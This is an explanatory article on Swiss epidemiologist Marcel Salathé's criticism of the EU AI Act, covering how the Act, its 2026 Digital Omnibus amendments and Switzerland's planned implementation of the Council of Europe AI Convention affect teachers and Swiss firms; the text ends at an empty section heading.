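# Marcel Salathé on AI policy in Switzerland and Europe

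## Marcel Salathé and the European AI law he comments on

Marcel Salathé is a Swiss digital epidemiologist, a professor at EPFL (the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne) and co-director of its AI Center. He thinks the European Union legislated on artificial intelligence too early and too vaguely, and that Switzerland should put its effort into training skilled people instead of trying to become independent in AI. The law he objects to is the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages.

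### Career

Salathé, a biologist by training, earned his doctorate in population genetics and evolutionary biology at ETH Zurich in 2007, according to Wikipedia's *Marcel Salathé*, then went to Stanford as a postdoctoral researcher. He joined the faculty of Pennsylvania State University in 2010 and moved to EPFL in 2015. His field, digital epidemiology, studies the spread of disease through the data people leave on phones and online, so it has always been partly computer science. EPFL appointed him in both life sciences and computer and communication sciences.

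The pandemic made him a public figure. According to RegHorizon's short biography, *Marcel Salathé*, he led the digital epidemiology group of the Swiss National COVID-19 Science Task Force, a panel of researchers that advised the authorities, and presided over the steering committee of the national research programme on COVID-19. No scientist appeared more often in the Swiss media in the first year of the pandemic, according to the profile *Marcel Salathé* on the site of Applied Machine Learning Days, a conference he co-founded.

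He also belonged to the group behind DP-3T (Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing), a protocol for warning people who had been near someone infected without telling any authority who had met whom. Each phone broadcasts random codes over Bluetooth, changing them often, and stores the codes it receives from nearby phones. A person who tests positive can upload the keys that generated their codes. Other phones download those keys and look for matches among the codes they have stored, so the record of encounters stays on the handset. RegHorizon's biography credits the group with the foundation of the exposure notification system that Apple and Google put on phones worldwide. USENIX's *Marcel Salathé, EPFL* says only that the group's work "influenced" that system, which is the safer claim because Apple and Google wrote their own software. Salathé helped to design a public health tool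 that collects as little data as possible, so his later complaints about EU privacy law probably do not come from indifference to privacy.

His standing in AI rests mostly on institutions he has started. In 2016 he founded the EPFL Extension School, which teaches digital skills online, and he was its academic director for five years. He also started the Applied Machine Learning Days, now one of Europe's larger conferences on the uses of machine learning. With Pascal Frossard, a professor of electrical engineering at EPFL, he founded the EPFL AI Center, whose stated mission is to combine research and teaching with "neutral AI know-how" for Swiss companies and public bodies. On Bluesky, Salathé also lists CH++, a Swiss association that campaigns for more scientific and technical competence in politics.

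Salathé comments on AI policy as a scientist who has advised the authorities and as an organiser of AI education, not as a lawyer. He has a stake in one of his recommendations, because more public money for education and research would help universities like EPFL.

### Posts, essays and a book

Salathé has written a good deal about AI but very little about regulating it. *EU backslides on AI rules*, Ibrahim's article for Swissinfo, the international service of the Swiss public broadcaster, quotes his view of the AI Act from a LinkedIn post. He was responding to the Digital Omnibus, a package that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed on 19 November 2025 to simplify and delay parts of EU digital law. Salathé was "happy" about the change of course. He called the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, "overly burdensome", and the AI Act "a premature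 sea of vagueness". The quoted lines contain no example of a vague provision or proposal for a better one.

Salathé writes at greater length in his newsletter, *Engineering Prompts*, for which the Reletter directory lists 55 issues. Recent issues include an estimate of the electricity used by a simple ChatGPT request (about 0.34 watt-hours), a reply to the alarm over a Stanford paper on AI and young people's jobs, and two essays on whether countries can be sovereign in AI. The first of these essays, *AI Sovereignty*, discusses regulation only as a constraint. In it, Salathé observes that Switzerland can write its own rules, but that they are heavily shaped by EU rules the Swiss have no say in making. The newsletter is free to read, and paid subscriptions fund activities of the AI Center.

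Salathé's interviews and broadcasts tend to be about work and education. In World Radio Switzerland's *Prof. Marcel Salathé* (2025), he talked for half an hour in June about jobs, using AI well and what to teach children. He also hosts the EPFL AI Center's *Inside AI Podcast*, where one episode asks what people should still learn when AI can do so much for them. An interview of 17 October 2025 is headlined "We've never lost control, and I don't see why we should today" and is listed by Avis d'experts, a site that collects media appearances by Swiss academics.

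In *Is Reliable Artificial Intelligence Possible?* (2017), published seven years before the AI Act, Salathé argued that society has to hold AI accountable, and that the only way to do so is to check it for biases and deliberate misinformation. He added that this "is not possible if the AI is privatized". He did not say who should do the checking or whether a law should require it, but the Act now obliges the makers of some AI systems to examine their data for bias, which is close to what he was asking for. His complaints about the Act, such as "premature" and "vagueness", are therefore more likely to concern its timing and drafting than its aims. He has made no known public statement on its levels of risk, its fines or its chapter on large models, so it is unclear which parts he would keep.

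Salathé's longest work on the subject is a book for general readers, *Kompass Künstliche Intelligenz* ("Compass Artificial Intelligence"). It explains how AI works, how far it has already entered daily life, and what dangers and opportunities it brings. Salathé mainly argues that people are living through the greatest technological revolution of all time, and his central question is how they can use the new possibilities without letting AI rule them. The French translation appeared in October 2025, and the newspaper *Le Temps* interviewed him about it that month. A summary in Ground News' *Marcel Salathé* (2025) gives the title in machine translation as "IA. How can we not lose the north?", from a French idiom for keeping one's bearings. It also mentions his optimism and his ideas for moving towards "a certain form of digital sovereignty". The French publisher is apparently EPFL Press, the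 university's imprint, which lists a book by Salathé under popular science.

The Swiss establishment has received the book warmly. Two former presidents of EPFL, Patrick Aebischer and Martin Vetterli, endorsed it, as did Daniel Borel, a founder of the computer-accessories company Logitech, though such endorsements are a form of advertising. Pascal Couchepin, a former member of the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member national government, discussed the book in a column, *How do you keep up with AI?* (Couchepin, 2026), published on 30 April in the magazine *Le Regard Libre*. He found it readable and helpful to people trying to make up their minds. He hesitated over Salathé's description of AI as "the most important invention in the history of mankind", which he thought showed conviction and perhaps a little temerity.

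### How the AI Act works

The EU formally adopted the Act in spring 2024 (Smuha and Yeung, *The European Union's AI Act*). This sort of law is unfamiliar to American lawyers, and Kaminski and Selbst (2026) explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that it takes its structure from Europe's product-safety regime.

That regime works much the same way for a toy, a lift or a medical device. The legislation sets out in general terms what a safe product must achieve. European standards bodies write the technical detail, and a manufacturer who follows their standards may presume that the product complies. The manufacturer then assesses the product, or pays an accredited outside body to do it where the law requires, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. National authorities check products once they are on the market. The AI Act extends this method to software. For example, it requires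 an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the standards to define what that means for a given kind of system. Some of the Act's vagueness comes from this division of labour.

How much the law requires depends on what a system is for. The Commission usually presents the Act as having four levels of risk. The highest level covers practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour and then treats them badly in an unrelated setting. The second covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The third covers systems that carry only transparency duties. A chatbot, for example, must make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine. The lowest level covers everything else, such as spam filters, and the Act requires almost nothing of these systems.

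A system can become high-risk by two routes. It may be a safety component of a product, or itself a product, that existing EU law already sends for outside assessment, as with many medical devices. Or its use may appear on a list attached to the Act, which covers eight fields:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services such as credit and welfare benefits
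- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- the courts and democratic processes

A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk label if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people.

Most of the obligations then apply to the provider, meaning the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A firm that wants to sell that software for ranking job applicants, for example, must set up a process for finding and reducing risks and keep it running for as long as the product is in use. Its training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and the firm must look for biases that could lead to discrimination. The firm must also write technical documentation and keep it for ten years. The software must log events automatically, come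 with usable instructions and allow a person to understand, override or stop it. It must also reach that appropriate level of accuracy and resist faults and attacks. Before the first sale, the firm assesses its own compliance, signs the declaration, attaches the CE mark and enters the product in an EU database. After the sale, it must keep monitoring performance and report serious incidents to the authorities.

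The employer that buys the software has fewer duties. It must follow the software's instructions, have a competent person oversee it, keep its logs and tell applicants that it plays a part in the decision.

General-purpose AI models fit this scheme badly, because a model that can write code, mark essays and draft contracts has no single purpose to classify. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them, and legislators added one during the negotiations. Every provider of such a model must document it, give technical information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk when training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of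 computer arithmetic. Above this threshold, a provider must also test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. The Commission enforces this chapter through its AI Office, while national authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act.

*The Frontiers of Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024) reproduces Article 99, which sets the maximum fine for a banned practice at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A group with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €140 million. Breaches of the high-risk and transparency duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%, as do breaches by providers of general-purpose models. Giving authorities false information carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. For small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups,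 Article 99 sets the maximum at the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million risks at most €350,000, even for a banned practice.

A company may have to comply with several other EU laws for the same product, including the GDPR, the Data Act on access to data and the Cyber Resilience Act on the security of digital products. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) found that each of these laws is well targeted on its own but that the combination is significantly complex.

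The legislators spread the start of the AI Act over three years. As first enacted, the timetable ran as follows.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans; duty to give staff a basic understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for new general-purpose models; most of the provisions on fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including those for the listed high-risk uses; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
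| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in products under existing safety law; deadline for general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 |

The contested dates are those for the high-risk rules. Within sixteen months of the Act's entry into force, the Commission proposed delaying parts of it to 2027. The proposal followed what Heesen and Ekstrand (2025), in *EU proposal to delay parts of its AI Act signal a policy*, describe as intense pressure from technology companies and the Trump administration.

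### Switzerland and the EU

Switzerland is not a member of the EU, so none of this is Swiss law, and Switzerland has no vote on EU laws. But it takes part in some of the single market and the EU is its most important trading partner, so Swiss politicians follow EU legislation closely. Ibrahim notes that the GDPR already prompted them to revise the Swiss data protection act.

The Federal Council normally drafts Swiss bills, including any on AI. Parliament elects its seven members for four-year terms. Each runs a department, but they make decisions as a body. The presidency passes to a different member every year and carries no authority over the others. Parliament amends and passes the Council's bills, and citizens who oppose a new law can force a national vote by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days.

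## Is the EU AI Act premature and too vague?

Salathé called the AI Act "premature" and a "sea of vagueness" in the November 2025 LinkedIn post that Ibrahim quotes. In the same post, he welcomed the EU's rethink of its digital rules and complained that the GDPR was "overly burdensome". He is not known to have published a longer argument for either criticism of the AI Act, and his essay on AI sovereignty does not name it. Other critics have argued both points in detail, though he may not accept everything they say.

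### Did the EU legislate too early?

Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter at the Commission, now thinks the EU rushed it. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, an essay hostile to the law, draws on an interview he gave to the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in September 2025. The Commission published its draft in April 2021. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the Council of Ministers, which represents the member states, was one week from finalising its own version.

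Mazzini describes "enormous time pressure" after that. An open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development, the Commission's president spoke of human extinction, and the terms of the Commission and the Parliament were due to end in 2024. Legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models to a nearly finished law but kept risk categories designed for single-purpose software. Mazzini now doubts that the EU should regulate AI as a technology at all, and would have preferred to close specific gaps in existing law. "We wanted to be first with a flashy AI law," says Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, in GZERO Media's *Europe's AI Act*, though he adds that its designers meant it to evolve.

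The rush over ChatGPT explains only part of the Act. Silicon Continent concedes that the list of high-risk uses is older. The objection to the list is that nobody can foresee how people will use a general technology. Grimm, in *Let Europeans use AI*, compares the task to predicting the uses of electricity in 1882, when Edison built his Pearl Street power station. Ebers (2024) also complains that the legislators relied on limited empirical evidence and fixed the categories of risk in advance.

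These critics disagree about which part of the Act came too soon. Mazzini's account is about the chapter on general-purpose models. Grimm wants to keep the rules for the most powerful models, because they address the worst dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI, but would rather ease or remove the high-risk rules. Salathé's word "premature" is consistent with either position.

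The Commission can also change the high-risk list without a new law. Article 7, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces as amended in 2026, lets it add, modify or remove uses. It can add uses only within the eight existing fields, and it can remove one only if that use no longer poses significant risks and removing it would not lower overall protection. The list is therefore probably easier to lengthen than to shorten.

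The main reply to the charge of prematurity is that AI can cause harm before the law is settled. David Vasella, a Swiss attorney who specialises in data and technology law, told Ibrahim that delaying the high-risk rules is dangerous because harmful applications will keep developing quickly. For example, the 2024 Act did not ban apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, and legislators added a ban only in 2026 (Köver, 2026, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*).

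Incidents in 2026 involving AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, also support this reply. But the high-risk list covers only some agents, because a system is high-risk only if its provider intends it for a listed use. A group of agents that sorts job applications would qualify, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat the linked agents as one system. An agent that does damage while doing an ordinary task would not count as high-risk.

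The duties that matter for that agent fall on the company behind the underlying model, which must report serious incidents if the model is powerful enough to pose systemic risk. Legislators added the chapter containing these duties in a hurry, but it was hardly too early. The duties already apply, while the separate duty to report serious incidents with listed high-risk systems begins only on 2 December 2027, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

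### Why the Act leaves so much open

Salathé's two criticisms partly conflict, because a more precise law would have become outdated sooner. Legislators could not have set a useful accuracy figure for every kind of software in 2021. They followed the product-safety model that Kaminski and Selbst describe and left the detail to technical standards. That is why someone can read the whole Act and still wonder what "human oversight" or "technical robustness" means in practice, as Minimize Regret's *Demystifying the Draft EU AI Act* (2024), a blog post on an early legal analysis, points out. The advantage is that engineers can revise a standard without amending the law.

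But the method depends on having the standards in time. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, shows that they have been delayed. In May 2023 the Commission asked the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management (how a company organises its work on AI), came out in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

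A company preparing for the original start date of August 2026 therefore had no official measure of "appropriate" accuracy. It could choose its own and risk an authority's disagreement, or hold back the product. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the missing documents would help firms turn the law's requirements into working procedures. For general-purpose models, the Commission had not even requested standards by October 2026. It points companies to a code of practice, but following the code, unlike following a standard, creates no legal presumption that they comply.

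The Commission also missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidance on which systems are high-risk, and published a draft on 19 May. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that there is no formal timetable for a final version. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

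The draft does clarify some practical questions. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that scores a private person's creditworthiness, but not software that judges a company's creditworthiness from its balance sheet. But the part of the draft on this list alone is about 150 pages long, which is a lot for a small firm to read to find out whether the rules apply to it.

Salathé's charge that the Act is too vague is better supported than his charge that it is premature, though much of the trouble came from late documents and not from the Act's wording. Someone who objects to vagueness could want more precise rules rather than fewer. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, argues that simplification should mean more precise regulation, with clear responsibilities and understandable requirements.

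### A teacher's homework tool

Grimm imagines a mathematics teacher in the spring of 2028 who spends a weekend building a tool for his class. The pupils take a quiz at the end of each week, and the tool then generates homework at each pupil's level. Grimm made a version of it in 20 minutes.

Point 3(b) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes", including when the results steer the learning of people in schools. On a plain reading, the tool is high-risk because the quiz evaluates what the pupils have learned and the homework steers what they learn next.

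The teacher could argue that the homework tool is not an AI system. One reader of Grimm's essay pointed out that a program written with the help of AI need not use AI when it runs. This argument probably works if the tool picks exercises by simple rules that the teacher wrote, but it almost certainly fails if a language model composes the homework.

He could also argue that he is not selling anything. Grimm, who stresses that he is not a lawyer, thinks this would not help. The Act also applies to people who put a system into service, and a teacher using a tool at work is not engaged in a purely personal activity.

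That leaves the exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work for a human assessment. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk label just by adding a human check, so it would not be enough for the teacher to check every worksheet before it goes out. The exemption also does not cover systems that profile people, and software that builds up a record of each pupil's ability may well do so. Even if he did qualify, he would have to document his reasoning and register the tool, according to Eduverse's text of Article 6.

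Without the exemption, the teacher would have the same provider duties as a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants. He would have to manage risks, such as the risk that the tool keeps underrating a pupil who reads slowly. He would also have to check his data for bias, keep logs and documents, make sure that a person could overrule the tool, assess its compliance and register it. Grimm adds that use at a public school would also require a fundamental rights impact assessment, a written study of whom the tool might harm and how. The teacher could not add a feature that inferred pupils' frustration from their faces, because the Act bans emotion recognition in schools in nearly all cases.

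For one teacher and one class, this is far out of proportion. It looks more sensible for a company that sells the same tool to thousands of schools, where one flaw could hold back many children. Point 3(b) doesn't distinguish between the two. Its wording is fairly clear but troublingly broad. The uncertainty is about related questions, such as whether an amateur counts as a provider and what counts as profiling.

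In practice, the teacher would probably never hear from an authority, and Grimm himself expects most such cases to go unnoticed. The Commission could also narrow the category in its final guidelines. Modulos, which sells compliance software, already tells large companies to look out for "credentialed training outcomes", and weekly homework does not lead to a credential.

Companies have more reason to worry. Silicon Continent describes a meeting with an American entrepreneur who had a similar product but would not enter the European market because he thought it would soon be illegal there. He was wrong, since the Act allows high-risk systems that meet its requirements, but his mistake would still leave Europe's schools without his product.

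### Does regulation explain Europe's lag?

Salathé's remark about the GDPR's burdens echoes a wider argument that regulation holds Europe back. Its best-known advocate, former European Central Bank president Mario Draghi, warned in a 2024 report to the Commission that excessively complex rules were hampering competitiveness and innovation. Dozens of companies, including Airbus and Lufthansa, later asked the EU in an open letter to suspend the AI Act for two years. In September 2025 Draghi called for pausing the Act's high-risk phase until its drawbacks were clearer.

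Some of the evidence for this argument is weak. Silicon Continent reports that American companies produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, while Chinese companies produced 15 and EU companies three. But the first duties under the AI Act did not apply until February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models started that August. The law is therefore hard to blame for the 2024 gap, although fear of it may have discouraged some investors.

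The GDPR offers a better test because it has applied since 2018. Grimm cites research that found American investment in EU ventures fell substantially after the law passed, with no such fall for American ventures. A worldwide slump would have hit both groups, so the difference suggests that the GDPR reduced investment in Europe somewhat. It doesn't show how much of Europe's overall lag the GDPR caused.

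Estimates of the GDPR's direct cost vary. Draghi has said that it raised the cost of data for European businesses by 20% relative to American ones. Grimm puts the cost of compliance at between $1.7 million for small and medium-sized firms and $70 million for large ones, and finds similar costs plausible for the AI Act. The lower figure can hardly be typical of small firms, and applying either figure to the AI Act is guesswork. Nobody can yet measure the cost of complying with the AI Act's high-risk rules, because they have not taken effect.

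Even supporters of a pause accept that other causes of Europe's weakness in AI matter more than the Act. *Should the EU Pause Its AI Act?*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, argues that delaying the Act for a year or two would not be enough, because Europe is so far behind in AI investment and development. Silicon Continent also blames the fragmented single market and an EU budget worth only about 1% of the Union's income. In contrast, Csernatoni (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, responds to the same weakness by calling for more investment and European digital infrastructure, and fears that deregulation will erode democratic oversight. In his essay on sovereignty, Salathé mainly blames Europe's weakness on low public investment in research and talent.

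The Act's drafters also had an economic theory. In *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, an interview on the site of the investment firm Brighteye, Mazzini recalls the prevailing belief that people would adopt AI more readily if they could trust it. The possibility that companies might leave because of the rules came up only in passing. The drafters' theory is as untested as the critics' claims about costs.

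### From the Digital Omnibus to the amended Act

The Commission responded to the complaints with the Digital Omnibus, the package Salathé welcomed. One of its proposals amended the AI Act. Another, which dealt with the GDPR and other data laws, provoked much of the anger.

Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer and privacy campaigner, called the package the biggest attack on Europeans' digital rights in years. It would have made it easier to train AI on personal data without explicit consent and narrowed the definition of personal data. Gianclaudio Malgieri, a law professor at Leiden, objected in Universiteit Leiden's *The Digital Omnibus is a risk for our digital rights* (2025) that whether data counted as personal would depend on what the company holding it claimed to know. Schrems also disputed the economic case, and Linklaters' *The EU Digital Omnibuses* quotes him as seeing no benefit for small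 European firms and a great deal for the "big guys".

Thierry Breton, who was one of the main contributors to the AI Act as a European commissioner, was defending his own work when he attacked the motive for changing it. "No one is fooled by the transatlantic origin of these attempts," he said. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, had publicly tied a deal on steel and aluminium tariffs to looser technology rules, which is evidence for Breton's claim. But European firms also wanted changes, and a badly designed rule is still badly designed if the American government opposes it.

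Vasella took a position between the two camps. He tended to agree with Salathé's criticism and thought it made sense to fix some very burdensome provisions. But he opposed leaving high-risk systems unregulated for longer, and he read the EU's retreat as a sign of growing dependence on the United States. His position fits the evidence best, because it separates the problems caused by a badly made rule from the question of whether a rule is needed.

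The Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the missing documents. As CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains, the rules for listed uses would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026. According to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the Council gave final approval on 29 June, and the new law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July. That was six days before the high-risk rules were originally due to start. The legislators dropped the link to standards and made the Commission's proposed deadlines the fixed start dates.

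| Rules | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems on the Annex III list, such as those for hiring or education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under existing safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI for fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

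The delay partly answers Salathé's complaint about timing, since the EU has in effect admitted that the high-risk rules were due to start before anyone was ready. The rules themselves have changed little. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says that the law keeps its risk-based approach and that the main changes concern deadlines, supervisors' powers and legal clarity. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) more harshly calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only gained time.

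The amended Act is slightly less vague. For instance, AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This change can help a manufacturer but not the teacher, because point 3(b) still covers his tool and the high-risk rules will already apply by the spring of 2028. The Commission had proposed dropping the requirement to register systems that qualify for the exemption, but legislators kept it.

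The new regulation barely addresses Salathé's complaint about the GDPR. It widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes, but it does not contain the broader changes to privacy law that Schrems opposed. Salathé has made no known comment on the adopted text. His criticism that the Act is vague may well become relevant again in December 2027, because the high-risk rules will start then whether or not CEN and CENELEC have finished the standards.

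## How far can Switzerland write its own AI rules?

Switzerland can write its own AI rules, but Salathé thinks the country is still "heavily shaped by EU rules" that it has no say in making. In his essay on sovereignty, he lists rules free from external pressure among the things a country needs to make its own decisions about AI. He gives no example of the EU's influence and does not say whether he would like Swiss rules to move closer to the EU's or further away.

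The best test of his observation is the Federal Council's decision of 12 February 2025, which set the course for Swiss AI law. Salathé does not mention it in the essay and has made no known public comment on it or on the Swiss law now in preparation. His dislike of the AI Act does not show what he thinks of the Swiss plan, because someone who opposes the EU's law could still find the Swiss plan too timid or unnecessary.

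### The Federal Council's decision

The Federal Council chose between three options that the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) had prepared. According to OFCOM's *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025), Switzerland could keep amending individual laws when problems appeared. It could ratify the AI Convention, a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is not part of the EU. Or it could ratify the treaty and implement it through a law modelled on the AI Act. OFCOM thought this last option could ease access to the EU market but would bring "a high level of regulation".

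The Council decided to ratify the treaty without copying the Act. According to OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Council wants to amend laws sector by sector wherever it can, so transport law, for instance, would deal with AI in vehicles. General rules will cover only matters central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. Industry standards, guidelines and voluntary commitments are meant to cover what the laws do not.

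OFCOM had described a light and a heavier way of applying the treaty to private firms, and a member of parliament named Marti asked the Council which one it wanted. The Council answered on 14 May 2025 that the rules would mainly affect the state, but would also hold private actors accountable where AI might affect fundamental rights (reproduced in datenrecht.ch's *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)*). That sounds closer to the light version, though the Council did not commit itself.

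Switzerland had a large say in the treaty. Its delegation chaired the negotiations among 57 countries, and Switzerland signed the treaty on 27 March 2025. Salathé's remark about having no say is therefore right about the AI Act but does not apply to the treaty, which Switzerland is now turning into law. The EU may not be the only source of outside pressure. Marti cited civil society groups that accused the negotiators of weakening the treaty, with Swiss help, to suit the United States. The Council answered that it had achieved its aims and that the flexible wording on private firms would allow more countries to ratify.

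### What the AI Convention requires

The Convention obliges states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the life of an AI system. It sets out seven principles, including transparency, equality and privacy. States must give people legal remedies and provide for the assessment of risks and harmful effects. They must also consider whether they need bans or moratoria, but the treaty itself does not ban any use of AI. It does not cover national defence or most research, and it lets states decide whether to apply it to national security.

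The treaty's effect on companies is less clear. A state must also address the risks of private AI, but it has wide discretion over how. OFCOM concludes that the treaty is relevant between private parties only where fundamental rights have some effect between them. Hiring is one example, because Swiss law forbids private employers to discriminate between women and men. The treaty would probably not cover a service that recommends films.

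Swiss law already meets some of these demands, such as public consultation on important questions, but falls short on others, including transparency and legal remedies. The largest gaps are the lack of a framework for assessing the risks of AI systems and the lack of a body or mechanism to oversee compliance. OFCOM found no corresponding Swiss rules for either. Switzerland therefore needs new legislation even for the light version of the treaty.

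For a company, the Swiss plan differs from the AI Act mainly in how much it leaves open.

| | AI Act | AI Convention and Swiss plan |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Public and private actors alike, across all sectors | Mainly public bodies; private firms where fundamental rights are at stake |
| Duties on private firms | Detailed requirements, heaviest for providers of high-risk systems | Still open; the Swiss draft will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and risk assessment |
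| Bans | A list of prohibited practices | None in the treaty; the Federal Council has not ruled them out |
| Enforcement | The AI Office and national authorities, which can impose large fines | Each state must create effective oversight; the Swiss draft will contain rules on supervision |

People who object to the AI Act's vagueness have little reason so far to prefer the Swiss plan. Companies can already read the Act's requirements, even if some are vague, but nobody outside the administration can yet say what the Swiss bill will require. In May 2025, the Federal Council called it "premature" to name specific measures against high-risk uses.

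### A later start

According to the Federal Chancellery, the Federal Office of Justice originally had until the end of 2026 to produce the draft. On 28 October 2026 the Council took note of the progress, and the government now plans to open the formal consultation, in which anyone can comment on the draft law, in spring 2027. The government will then revise the bill, both chambers of parliament will debate it, and there may be a national vote. The law is therefore unlikely to take effect before 2029, more than a year after the EU's rules for listed high-risk systems begin.

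With the October update, OFCOM published a survey of what federal agencies are doing about AI in fields such as energy, health and the media. It also published a guide for associations and companies that want to write a code of conduct, with model text at three levels of detail. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* calls the guide a toolbox for voluntary measures, and neither document obliges companies to do anything. The documents also cannot replace the bill, because OFCOM found in its analysis that self-regulation without government measures would not satisfy the treaty.

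Compatibility with the EU is a consideration even in this voluntary work. OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the plan for the non-binding measures would pay particular attention to compatibility with Switzerland's main trading partners. The Council had asked from the start for options compatible with the AI Act. Both support Salathé's claim that EU rules shape Swiss ones, although the Council still chose a different model.

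### How the AI Act reaches Swiss companies

The Act applies to many companies outside the EU. *The EU AI Act* (Staub, Eichenberger and Rizza, 2025), a note from the Swiss law firm Lenz & Staehelin, describes two main ways a Swiss company can come under the Act.

A company comes under the Act if it puts an AI system on the EU market, even if it has no office there. Prices in euros, delivery to EU countries or advertising aimed at EU customers can be enough to show that it is offering its product in the EU. A company can also come under the Act if people in the EU use what its system produces, even when the software runs entirely on servers in Switzerland. OFCOM explains that without this second rule, a business could escape the Act by running a system abroad and sending the results back to the EU.

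Suppose a small company in Lausanne with a yearly turnover of €4 million launches software in January 2028 that reads CVs and ranks candidates. Its first customers include an employer in Lyon and one in Zurich, and each uses the software only to fill jobs in its own country.

By selling its software in Lyon, the Lausanne company is putting a product on the EU market, and recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The exemption for minor tasks will not help, because software that scores candidates almost certainly profiles them. The company therefore has all the duties of a provider. Because it is outside the EU, Article 22 also requires it to appoint a representative inside the Union, which a competitor in Lyon would not need. If it breaks the high-risk rules, the maximum fine for a company of its size is 3% of its worldwide turnover, including Swiss sales, which comes to €120,000.

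The AI Act does not apply to the Zurich sale, but other laws do. economiesuisse's *KI in der Schweiz* (2023), a position paper from the Swiss business federation, lists existing laws that cover AI, including the Data Protection Act and the Gender Equality Act. The employer must tell candidates how it uses their data. If the software alone rejects someone, the employer must disclose that and let the candidate ask for a person to review the decision. The employer also must not discriminate by sex, whether a manager or a program draws up the shortlist.

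These duties fall mostly on the employer in Zurich, not on the company that wrote the software. If the program consistently ranks women too low, a rejected candidate can take action only if she suspects that something is wrong. The EU's rules are meant to catch the fault before the software is first sold. OFCOM acknowledges the weakness on the Swiss side and sees a need for legislation on some aspects of AI in hiring, so the difference between the Swiss and EU sales may shrink.

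A use of AI that falls outside the AI Act can easily come under it. If the Zurich employer uses the same software to choose staff for an office in Milan, the Act applies because people in the EU are using the software's output.

This company saves little from Switzerland's lighter rules. It has to test and document the software to sell it in Lyon anyway, and it sells the same version in Zurich. It does avoid some work, such as monitoring the Zurich installation and reporting incidents there to an EU-style authority. It could sell a cheaper, untested version in Switzerland, but it would then have to maintain two products, and a careful employer might prefer the one with the CE mark. A competitor that sells only in Switzerland saves nearly the whole cost of compliance.

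The Lausanne company would not automatically be better off if Switzerland had copied the Act. In its answer to Marti, the Federal Council pointed out that easier access to the EU market would require both equivalent Swiss rules and an amendment to the agreement under which Switzerland and the EU recognise each other's conformity assessments. Switzerland can adopt equivalent rules alone, but it needs the EU's consent to amend the agreement. Even then, the agreement would probably help a maker of medical devices more, because such devices often need an outside assessment, while a provider of CV software assesses its own product.

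Salathé's observation thus fits exporters very well, because the rules that count for them come from Brussels, whatever parliament in Bern decides. It fits companies that sell only in Switzerland much less well, and for public authorities the Swiss bill will matter more than the AI Act.

### Business against a Swiss AI Act

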